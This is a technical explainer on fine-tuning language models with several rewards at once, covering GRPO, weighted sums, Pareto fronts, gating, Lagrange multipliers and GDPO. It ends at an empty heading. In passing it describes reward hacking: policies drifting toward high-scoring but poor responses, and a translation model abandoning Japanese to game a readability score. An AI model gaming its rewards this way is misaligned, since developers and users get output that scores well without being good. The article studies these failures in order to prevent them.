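# Balancing Several Rewards When Fine-Tuning Language Models

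## Training a language model on several rewards at once

A large language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text and then, usually, on curated pairs of instructions and good answers. Neither stage teaches the model to rank two plausible answers. Reinforcement learning does so by using a scoring procedure to grade the model's answers, then training the model to make the kinds of answer that scored well more likely.

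A single reward is rarely enough, because a correct answer can be far too long and a helpful one can be dangerous. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with rewards for accurate answers, the required format and consistent use of one language, and added rewards for helpfulness and safety in a last stage. All these rewards affect the same updates to the same model, but not always equally.

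### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. In each round of training, the policy samples several responses to every prompt in a batch, and a reward function gives each response a numerical score. The reward function may be a rule that checks the final answer against a known one, a set of tests that runs the model's code, or a separate model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. The algorithm then updates the policy's parameters to make higher-scoring responses more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The next round samples new responses from the updated policy.

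A reward is only an imperfect measure of the *objective*, the quality the developer wants. Under enough training pressure a policy can drift towards responses that score well without being good, which is known as *reward hacking*. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

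where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy now produces some response ten times as often as the starting model did. That response loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, from its reward. The charge grows without limit for text that the starting model would almost never have written, which is why, as Wang and colleagues' survey explains, the penalty discourages degenerate outputs that happen to score well. It is common but not universal: the recipes for two recent models, OLMo 3 and Magistral, leave it out.

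### GRPO with one reward

A score of 0.7 means little until one knows how other responses to the same prompt did. The *advantage* of a response expresses that comparison, and it sets the direction and size of the update. Older methods trained a second network to predict the score to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one: it samples a group of $G$ responses to a prompt and compares them with each other. The advantage of response $i$ is

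$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

with "std" for the standard deviation, the spread of the group's scores. Every token in the response receives this same number. A positive advantage raises the tokens' probabilities, a negative one lowers them, and a clipping rule limits how far a single step can go.

If a model gives four responses to a maths problem and only one is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, so the right response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With two right and two wrong, the advantages would be +1 and −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) counts this among GRPO's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation gives bigger advantages to prompts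 whose responses vary little in correctness. If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to that round's update when correctness is the only reward. When there are several rewards, another one can determine what the model learns from that problem.

### A maths assistant with three rewards

A maths assistant might be trained to give answers that are correct, short and clearly explained. It could receive a separate reward of 1 or 0 for each quality, depending on whether the final answer matches the known one, whether the response stays within a length limit, and whether it sets out its steps. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with nearly the same rewards, which they call accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

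The usual way to merge the three is a *weighted sum*, also called linear scalarization:

$$r = w_1\, r_{\text{correct}} + w_2\, r_{\text{short}} + w_3\, r_{\text{clear}}$$

The total then replaces the single reward in the GRPO formula, and the weights normally stay fixed for the whole run. Lu and colleagues tried several settings, including an accuracy-focused one (0.5 for correctness, 0.25 each for brevity and clarity) and an efficiency-focused one (0.25 for correctness, 0.375 each for brevity and clarity). The choice of weights can change which of two responses scores higher. Under the first setting, a response that is correct and clear but too long scores 0.75, and one that is wrong but short and clear scores 0.5. Under the second, the correct response scores 0.625 and the wrong one 0.75.

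### The Pareto front and saturation

With three scores per model, "better" is often undefined. Suppose three training runs of the assistant end with these shares of responses earning each reward:

| Model | Correct | Short | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

One result beats another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. B beats C, so moving from C to B lowers no score. Neither A nor B beats the other. Moving from B to A gives up correctness for brevity and clarity, and the definition doesn't determine whether that trade is worthwhile. The *Pareto front* is the set of attainable results that no other attainable result beats. If training could reach only these three, A and B would make up the front.

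When training improves one reward and worsens another, the loss may be avoidable. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to answer correctly and stay within 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the share of responses over the limit fell from 91.5% to 10.8%, but accuracy also fell, from 29.8% to 23.1%. A variant that puts each reward on its own scale reached 29.4% accuracy with only 6.5% of responses over the limit. Because the variant did better on both measures, the GRPO result was off the Pareto front, and most of its loss in accuracy was unnecessary.

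*Saturation* describes a single reward: how close it is to its ceiling. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, measure it from the mean reward over a batch:

$$s = \frac{\text{mean reward} - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

A reward's saturation is the position of its mean within its possible range, from 0 at the minimum to 1 at the maximum. For a reward that runs from −3 to 3, a mean of 1.5 gives a saturation of 0.75. Model A's brevity reward has a saturation of 0.98 and its correctness reward 0.50. Saturation shows how much further a reward could rise in principle, but the model may be unable to achieve that increase. If the model can't solve half the problems, its correctness reward will level off at a saturation of 0.50, well short of the maximum.

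Wang and colleagues point out that a reward near its upper bound can keep substantial influence on training as long as it varies within groups. GRPO uses differences within a group, so a brevity reward at 0.98 still affects training in any group where one response out of four exceeds the limit.

### Two problems called "bottleneck"

*DRBO* (Chen, Gao et al., 2025), a paper on changing reward weights during training, calls the metric on which a model does worst the "bottleneck". It argues by analogy that the weakest component of a system constrains the whole, so a model that trains only on its average reward may neglect the metric that holds it back. An earlier version of the paper, *Mitigating Short Board Effect via Dynamic Reward Balancing in Multi-reward LLM Optimization*, called this metric the "short board", after the shortest stave of a wooden barrel, which limits how much water the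 barrel can hold. In the table above, correctness is model A's short board.

People also use "bottleneck" to describe training in which an easy reward supplies most of the signal and a harder one stops improving. *Dominance* is a better word for this, because it refers to the updates and not the finished model. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) describe how objectives that are easy to optimise can dominate the combined score, so that a harder one stalls or gets worse even while the combined score goes up.

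The maths assistant shows how dominance can create a weakest metric. Early in training, it writes four responses to a hard problem. All are clear but wrong; two are short and two are long. With the accuracy-focused weights, the short ones score 0.5 and the long ones 0.25, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. Correctness has half the total weight but contributes nothing, because every response scores zero on it. Cutting the weight on brevity from 0.25 to 0.05 would leave both advantages unchanged, because GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, however small it is.

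Updates on problems of this kind repeatedly favour shorter responses. Hard problems tend to need long working, so shorter responses make correct answers even rarer. More groups then contain only wrong answers, and correctness no longer affects the updates from those groups. Brevity and clarity rise towards 1 while correctness stays at 0.50, and the run ends with model A.

This example is constructed, but parts of it have appeared in experiments. In the training run by Liu and colleagues, the length reward was close to its maximum within about the first 100 of 500 steps. Correctness fell during those steps, then recovered. They also report that when one objective is much easier than the rest, the model often maximises it regardless of the assigned weights.

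Lu and Jiang studied a case even closer to the assistant. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, a small open model, for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on the MATH-500 problem set. The model's final accuracy was 0.535 when accuracy was the only reward and 0.359 when the reward was a weighted sum of all three. With conciseness alone, accuracy fell to zero. Reinforcement learning is unstable, so accuracy can fall during training even with one reward. In the accuracy-only runs it finished 0.059 below its peak, compared with 0.141 with all three rewards. Most of the 0.141 drop therefore came from training on the rewards together, an effect called *interference*.

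It is less clear how far this generalises, because it depends heavily on the model. Lu and Jiang trained three small models on the same problems, using ten ways of combining the rewards, and found interference in 19 of the 30 runs. Eighteen of those were on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain weighted sum caused interference.

The same figures show why the two problems need separate names. Accuracy was still poor, at 0.535, in the run where no other reward competed for the updates. Competition accounts for about 0.18 of the model's shortfall in accuracy. The rest has other causes, such as the difficulty of the problems, and rebalancing the three rewards is unlikely to remove it. Dominance can also do little harm if the neglected reward was already high when the easy one began to dominate.

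Whether a low score on one metric is a fault depends on what the developer wants. On a simple average, model A beats model B by 0.82 to 0.80, so a training run with equal weights that ended at A would have done what its weights specified. B is ahead with the accuracy-focused weights, 0.775 to 0.74, and also when the models are compared only on their weakest metric, 0.70 to 0.50. Chen and colleagues write that the aim is typically to "avoid weaknesses in any individual metric", which is a value judgement. It is easier to share when a maths assistant gets half its answers wrong than when the weak metric is a minor one added late in the project. Even in their paper, the overall score is an average over the metrics, so it can rise without any improvement in the weakest one.

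## Choosing how the rewards are combined

Averaging metrics, like any weighted sum, lets a high score on one metric make up for a low score on another. Suppose a grader scores two explanations from 0 to 1. The first gets 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for clarity, and the second gets 0.55 for both. With equal weights, the first gets the higher average, 0.60 versus 0.55, despite its poor accuracy. A developer who dislikes that result can change the weights or combine the rewards in a different way.

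The weighted sum is still the usual choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with an uncertain model of the world, describes linear rules as by far the most popular for problems with several objectives. Lu and Jiang give the Kimi language models as an example of training with fixed weights. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Liu and colleagues list rule-based outcome rewards, length penalties and language-consistency rewards, but do not say how these are combined.

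The weighted sum is simple and comes with a guarantee. If every weight is positive and training finds the policy with the highest possible sum, that policy lies on the Pareto front, because any policy that did better on one reward without doing worse on another would have a higher sum. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) adds that the guarantee weakens when a weight is zero, since training may then miss an improvement in the ignored objective that wouldn't lower the others.

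The weakness of a weighted sum is that it trades one reward against another at a fixed rate. With a weight of 0.5 on correctness and 0.25 on brevity, one more correct answer adds as much to the total reward as two more short ones, whether the model gets 10% or 90% of its answers right.

### Products and worst cases

Multiplying the rewards makes a low score harder to offset:

$$r = r_1^{w_1} \times r_2^{w_2} \times \cdots \times r_n^{w_n}$$

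When rewards are multiplied, their exponents act as weights. With both exponents set to 1, the second explanation scores 0.30 and the first scores 0.27. Raising the first explanation's accuracy by 0.1 would add 0.09 to its product, while raising its clarity by 0.1 would add only 0.03, so improving the lower score helps more. A product suits requirements that must all be met, because when every reward is 0 or 1, the product is 1 only if the response meets all of them.

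If no response in a group meets every requirement, multiplying the rewards gives them all zero, and GRPO gets no training signal from the group, even when one response came much closer than the others. Negative rewards cause a different problem, because two of them multiply to a positive reward. Liu and colleagues used a correctness reward that runs from −3 to 3 when they trained models to call software tools, and two rewards of −2 on such a scale would multiply to +4.

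The minimum is stricter still:

$$r = \min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$$

Here the second explanation scores higher, 0.55 to 0.30. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses the minimum to prepare a policy for the worst case, where each $r_i$ is the result under one possible scenario. A developer might use the minimum when one bad quality makes a response useless. But it ignores every score except the lowest, so an explanation with 0.3 for accuracy and 0.9 for clarity does no better than one with 0.3 for both. The rewards also need comparable scales, or the one on the smallest scale may always be the minimum.

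Smooth Tchebycheff scalarization is a softer version. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) gives it in a form suited to rewards:

$$r = -\tau \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} \exp\!\left(\frac{w_i\,(z_i - r_i)}{\tau}\right)$$

Each $z_i$ is an ideal score, so $z_i - r_i$ is the remaining distance to it, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the rule concentrates on the largest weighted distance. As $\tau$ approaches zero, only that largest distance counts. As $\tau$ grows, the rule ranks outcomes as a weighted sum would. Suppose the ideals are 1 and the weights are 0.5 for the two explanations. At $\tau = 0.1$, the second explanation scores higher, at −0.29 against −0.35, and 95% of the gradient on the first explanation's score goes to accuracy. At $\tau = 1$, the first scores higher, at −0.90 against −0.92, and accuracy's share of the gradient falls to 57%.

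The drawback is that this method depends on the ideal scores. A reward that runs from 0 to 1 has an obvious ideal, but a learned reward model may have no known maximum. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents with adjustable priorities, replaces the unknown ideal with a moving estimate.

With all of these rules except the weighted sum, the result also depends on whether the developer applies the rule to each response or to the model's averages. Suppose half of a model's responses are correct but long, and the other half are short but wrong. Its averages are 0.5 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. But every response scores 0 on one of the two, so the average of the minimums is 0. An equally weighted sum gives 0.5 either way.

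### Repairing weak scores before polishing strong ones

Learned reward models can keep giving higher scores for improvements that nobody would notice. Developers commonly train them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. Suppose people would prefer response P to a good reference answer 99% of the time, and response Q 99.9% of the time. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that training on the raw scores with a KL penalty coefficient of 1 multiplies the probability of Q relative to P by ten, although the two responses are about equally good.

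Their remedy is to transform each reward before adding:

$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r_i^{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference answer, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. Each term is therefore the log of the probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. When a score is well below the reference, the term rises by almost as much as the score does, so improving a weak score still counts nearly in full. Above the reference, the term levels off quickly, and the factor of ten between P and Q shrinks to 1.01.

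This rule adds the logs of probabilities, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one response would beat the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, and a second would do so 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores have the same sum, so training on that sum favours neither. With the transformed rewards, the products are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.45 for the second, so training raises the probability of the first relative to the second by a factor of about 1.8.

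To test the rule, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model for helpfulness and harmlessness and compared the result with the best of nine weighted sums. They counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, according to a larger reward model not used in training. The model trained on the transformed rewards won more often at the same drift from the starting model, and the gap was widest at high drift, where reward hacking set in. Some of this advantage was to be expected, because the rule aims for responses that are good on both qualities and the test counted only those as wins. In separate runs with one reward at a time, the transform also reduced two known shortcuts, formatting answers as lists and telling the user to consult a professional.

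The method needs a reference answer for every prompt. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness alone, they estimated the 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on each prompt. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than using no transform. The references also act as weights, because lowering the reference for one reward makes that reward saturate sooner, so more of the training goes toward improving the other. The link to probabilities assumes that, for a given response, people judge helpfulness and harmlessness independently.

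### Trade-offs that no weights select

A common objection to weighted sums is that they cannot reach some good trade-offs at all. Suppose a model can produce three outcomes on two objectives: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). None of them beats another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, their scores are

$$w, \qquad 1-w, \qquad 0.45$$

Since $w$ and $1-w$ add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more, so the third outcome loses whatever the weights.

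Lu and colleagues explain this geometrically. Choosing weights is like setting the tilt of a straight line (or a flat surface, with more than two objectives) and sliding it inwards from beyond the best outcomes until it touches one of them. The line can touch points where the front bulges outwards, but not points in a dent. They conclude that fixed weights provably miss these dents, the non-convex parts of the front, and give this as one reason to change the weights during training.

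The weighted sum is right to reject the third outcome if mixtures of outcomes count. A model that produces the first and second outcomes equally often averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.45, 0.45) on both objectives, so the third outcome is no longer on the front. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves more generally that if policies may choose at random, the averages they can achieve form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape without dents. Weighted sums can then find every Pareto-optimal policy. Language models sample their responses at random, so in principle this result applies to them.

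This reply can fail for a trained network because the proof assumes that every possible policy is available, while training searches only the parameter settings of one network. If one network achieves (1, 0) and another achieves (0, 1), averaging their parameters need not produce a network that behaves like each of them half the time, and the result may do well on neither objective. Lu and colleagues describe the mapping from parameters to objectives as highly non-convex for this kind of training, which makes dents possible but does not show that any particular model's front has one. The reply can also fail at deployment. A system that always outputs the most probable text has no randomness left, so it delivers one of the two extremes every time.

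Even a perfect mixture may not be what a developer wants. If the two objectives are correctness and clarity, the mixture gives half its users a correct answer they can't follow and the other half a clear answer that is wrong. A developer who wants each answer to be tolerable on both counts would prefer responses that score (0.45, 0.45). Scoring each response by the product or the minimum of its two rewards would also favor these responses, because both methods give the two extremes, and therefore any mixture of them, a score of zero.

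Mixtures are also hard to control. With equal weights and no KL penalty, (1, 0), (0, 1) and every mixture of them tie at 0.5, and a tiny change in the weights makes one extreme the only optimum. The KL penalty makes this shift more gradual. Suppose the starting model produces the three outcomes equally often and the penalty's coefficient is 0.1. The best policy under equal weights then produces each extreme 38% of the time and the compromise 23% of the time. Moving the first weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the first outcome's share from 38% to 74%.

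Smooth Tchebycheff avoids the tie without relying on a penalty. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) proves that, when the achievable averages form a convex polytope, each set of positive weights selects exactly one result on the front, and every result on the front is selected by some set of weights. Smooth Tchebycheff was also the most robust of the rules compared in *GraphAllocBench* on fronts with deep dents, though those experiments did not involve language models.

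### Making an easy reward conditional

Weights can also fail to steer a model for a reason unrelated to the shape of the front: one reward is much easier to earn than another. Gating deals with this by paying the easy reward only when a response has met the hard one. For the maths assistant,

$$\tilde r_{\text{short}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{short}} & \text{if } r_{\text{correct}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

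where $t$ is a threshold. If both rewards are 0 or 1, the gated reward is simply their product. The developer can still add it to the correctness reward with a weight, so a correct but long response keeps some credit.

In the earlier example of a hard problem, all four responses were clear but wrong, and the weighted sum favoured the two short ones. If brevity is rewarded only when the answer is correct, each response scores 0.25 for clarity and nothing else, so every advantage is zero and the problem no longer pushes the model towards shorter answers.

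Liu and colleagues compared gating with changing the reward weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B, using the same two rewards and 4,000-token limit as for the smaller model. They held the weight on correctness at 1 and varied the weight on length. With equal weights, a wrong short answer and a correct long one both earn 1, whereas gating lowers the wrong answer's total to 0 and leaves the correct one's at 1. The table gives AIME results for runs with GDPO, the variant that scales each reward separately.

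| Length reward | Weight on length | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Ungated | 1.0 | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Ungated | 0.5 | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Ungated | 0.25 | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Gated | 1.0 | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Gated | 0.5 | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Gated | 0.25 | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight on length raised accuracy by only 0.7 points and the share of over-length responses by only 0.6 points. Gating at full weight raised accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but over-length responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Longer responses may account for part of the accuracy gain, but not all of it, because the untrained model exceeded the limit seven times as often and was still less accurate.

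The evidence for higher accuracy is modest. AIME has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points equals between one and two problems, although the researchers sampled 16 answers to each. Average accuracy across all five maths benchmarks rose from 68.8% to 70.4%. Under ordinary GRPO, gating at full weight left the five-benchmark average unchanged at 68.3% and raised over-length responses on AIME from 2.1% to 29.2%.

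Liu and colleagues also argue that changing a reward's weight has more predictable effects after gating. On the easier MATH benchmark, lowering the gated reward's weight in steps from 1.0 to 0.25 did steadily raise the share of over-length responses, from 1.4% to 5.1%. On AIME, however, nearly all the change came in the first step, from 1.0 to 0.75, which raised the share from 12.3% to 31.9% without improving accuracy.

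Under gating, a wrong answer earns nothing for being short, so the rewards don't discourage the model from rambling on problems it can't solve. This is a particular drawback if the developer wanted brevity to save computing power.

### Enforcing a limit with a Lagrange multiplier

Sometimes a developer knows the result they want but not the weight that would produce it. They might want the maths assistant to be as accurate as possible while at least 90% of its responses stay within the length limit. A *Lagrange multiplier* is a weight that training adjusts until the model meets such a limit. Writing $J$ for the average of a reward over the model's responses, the problem becomes

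$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \ J_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\,(J_{\text{short}} - 0.9)$$

The policy raises this quantity while the multiplier $\lambda$ lowers it. At any given moment the policy trains on an ordinary weighted sum, $r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{short}}$. After each round, the algorithm moves the multiplier in proportion to the shortfall and stops it from going below zero:

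$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(0.9 - J_{\text{short}})\big)$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight reacts. With $\eta = 2$ and a multiplier that starts at zero, three rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Share of short responses | Shortfall from 0.9 | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | +0.20 | 0.80 |
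| 3 | 0.96 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.68 |

The model misses the limit in the first two rounds, so the weight on brevity rises. By the third round the model more than meets the limit, and the weight begins to fall. If the share stayed at 0.96, the weight would reach zero after six more rounds, and training would then reward only correctness until responses grew too long again.

The delay is a weakness, because brevity still has a weight of 0.68 after the model has met the limit. An impossible limit is worse, because the multiplier never stops growing. If the share of short responses could never exceed 0.85, for example, the multiplier would grow by at least 0.1 every round, and brevity would eventually dominate training.

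The method is much older than language models. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models with several rewards, mainly to stop training from pushing a reward too far. They trained GPT-2, a small early model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how much the model's wording overlapped with a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As either reward rose, a separate quality score first improved and then fell. They call these turning points "proxy points" and used them as the limits.

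In their most successful version, the main reward was for staying close to the starting model, and each of the other two rewards had to equal its proxy point. Because the target was exact, a reward's multiplier could become negative and penalise the reward for going too high. This version and one that only required the rewards to reach their proxy points both beat training with fixed weights. The researchers chose the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points, so the comparison was fair in that respect. When they trained for three times as long, the version with exact targets was also more stable than fixed weights. Setting the limits 10% higher or lower made the results worse.

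This was a small test, with two rewards and an average of automatic text metrics in place of human judgement. Finding the proxy points also required that quality score, which in a real project would mean paying for human ratings. The multipliers were unstable and needed several fixes. The researchers squeezed them into a fixed range and reduced the momentum in their updates, because otherwise a weight could stay high long after the model had met its limit. A later reimplementation, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), also responded slowly with one of the squeezing functions and used a simple cut-off at −1 and 1 instead.

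Moskovitz and colleagues note that the standard procedure guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies seen during training, not for the last policy, which is the one a developer would release. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), averaging the parameters of a large model is not a workable substitute. That paper replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty, $\lambda \max(0,\ \text{cost} - \text{limit})$, which applies only while the average cost is above the limit. The penalty takes effect without delay, but it keeps violations small instead of ruling them out, and the developer has to choose its size. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) keeps the multipliers, one for each hard limit, and changes the updates so that the last policy converges. Limits of this kind are common in safety training. Safe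 RLHF, for example, uses one to restrain harmful output.

Lu and Jiang compared some of these rules by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The Lagrangian method and smooth Tchebycheff both finished with an accuracy of about 0.44, against about 0.36 for the weighted sum. Lu and Jiang's own reweighting method reached 0.42, but with responses only a quarter to a third as long as those from the Lagrangian method and smooth Tchebycheff. Accuracy under those two rules also fell by at least 0.10 from its peak during training, so changing the rule changed the trade-off without removing the interference.

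### Postponing the choice

All these rules fix the trade-off before training ends, which is a problem when users want different trade-offs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) proves that a model trained with a weak enough KL penalty for one set of weights will be suboptimal under any other set that favours a different response. A steerable model allows the weights to be chosen when it is used. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, built one by writing the weights into the prompt. For each training prompt, they draw weights at random, such as 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and state them in a prefix. The model writes two responses, which are ranked by the sum of their rewards under those weights. The model is then updated with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which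 learns from pairs of better and worse responses. After training, anyone who controls the prefix can change the trade-off by editing the numbers.

On dialogue and summarisation tasks, this model gave better compromises than the alternatives Gupta and colleagues tested. One alternative was to train a separate model for each reward and average the models' parameters. When those models were trained with DPO, this approach scored higher on each reward separately, but the blends in between were worse. Blending can also be erratic. In *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), some ordinary blends of models tuned for helpfulness and verbosity lost much of their helpfulness, while a restricted form of fine-tuning made the blends change smoothly.

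Steering still requires a rule for combining the rewards. Gupta and colleagues train on weighted sums, as does *COS-DPO* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which feeds the weights into the model through a modified prefix. Ren and colleagues expect their method to recover the whole front only if the front is smooth and convex and the model has enough capacity. Results also depend on which weights are used in training. Gupta and colleagues got their best results on dialogue by sampling all combinations of weights equally often, and on summaries by favouring combinations in which one reward had most of the weight.

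## Putting the rewards on a common scale

How much a reward influences the model depends on its spread as well as its weight, whether a developer sets the weights before training or a user picks them afterwards. GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group of responses, so a reward that varies widely can outweigh one that varies little, even when their weights are equal.

Suppose two uncorrelated rewards have equal weights, and their standard deviations within a group are 1.5 and 0.5. Variances of uncorrelated rewards add up, so the sum has a variance of 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The wide reward supplies 90% of it and the narrow one 10%. In general, with $\sigma_i$ for the standard deviation of reward $i$,

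$$\text{share}_i = \frac{w_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}$$

GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change these shares, because it divides the summed reward by a single number. To give the two rewards equal influence, the developer would have to triple the weight of the reward with the narrower spread.

The shares also drift during training, because a reward's standard deviation changes with how often responses earn it. When a fraction $p$ of responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 if half the responses earn the reward but 0.3 if one in ten does. If the maths assistant solves 10% of its problems and keeps half its responses short, equal weights give correctness about 26% of the variance and brevity 74%, assuming the two are uncorrelated.

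Conflict between the rewards makes the imbalance worse. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) derives the correlation between each reward and the GRPO advantage for large groups. For the two uncorrelated rewards above, it is 0.95 for the wide reward and 0.32 for the narrow one. If the rewards have a correlation of −0.5 with each other, the narrow reward's correlation with the advantage drops to −0.19. Updates then tend to favour responses that score worse on the narrow reward, even though its weight is positive.

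The same researchers saw small models neglect one reward in this way when trained to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy. The other was a Japanese readability score, which varied more than BLEURT in the run for which they plotted the spread of each reward. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its BLEURT score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model eventually stopped using Japanese characters, and one of its outputs was a simple English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability.

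### How GRPO loses distinctions

Adding the rewards before scaling them also discards information. Liu and colleagues show this with two responses per prompt and two rewards of 0 or 1, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, which gives the same advantages. A response that earned both rewards therefore gets no more credit than one that earned a single reward. (These figures use the sample standard deviation. The population version, used in the earlier examples, gives −1 and +1 in both cases.)

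This fault is fairly mild with only two responses. The update favours the better response either way, and GRPO discards only information that could justify giving one prompt more weight than another. In larger groups, it also fails to distinguish which reward a response earned. Suppose the maths assistant writes four responses to a problem: one correct but long, two wrong but short, and one wrong and long. With equal weights on correctness and brevity, the totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO encourages the correct response and the two wrong short ones equally.

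Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but do not divide by the standard deviation. Groups with totals of (0, 1) and (0, 2) then get different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. In the group of four, the three tied totals still get the same advantage.

### GDPO step by step

GDPO scales each reward before adding. For response $i$ and reward $k$, it works as follows.

1. Normalise each reward within its group:

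$$A_{k,i} = \frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}{\text{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,G})}$$

2. Multiply by the weights and add:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, A_{k,i}$$

3. Normalise the results over the whole batch of prompts:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as the developer adds rewards. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

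In the two-response example, when the totals are 0 and 1, the responses differ on one reward. That reward contributes −0.71 and +0.71, and the other contributes nothing. When the totals are 0 and 2, the responses differ on both rewards, so the contributions add up to −1.41 and +1.41. If these two groups made up the whole batch, its standard deviation would be 1.29 and the final advantages would be ±0.55 and ±1.10, so earning both rewards now counts twice as much as earning one.

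For the group of four, the results before the batch step, with the population standard deviation, are:

| Response | Correct | Short | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but long | 1 | 0 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Wrong but short (two responses) | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

The correct response now ranks higher because correctness was rarer than brevity in this group. GDPO favours whichever quality is rarer, so on an easy problem with many correct answers and few short ones, it would favour the short ones.

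GDPO still leaves some ties. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two responses in a group of three earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, so every total is 1. The normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first reward and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second. With equal weights, these sum to zero for every response, so GDPO finds no signal, although Liu and colleagues expect it to.

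### GDPO against GRPO

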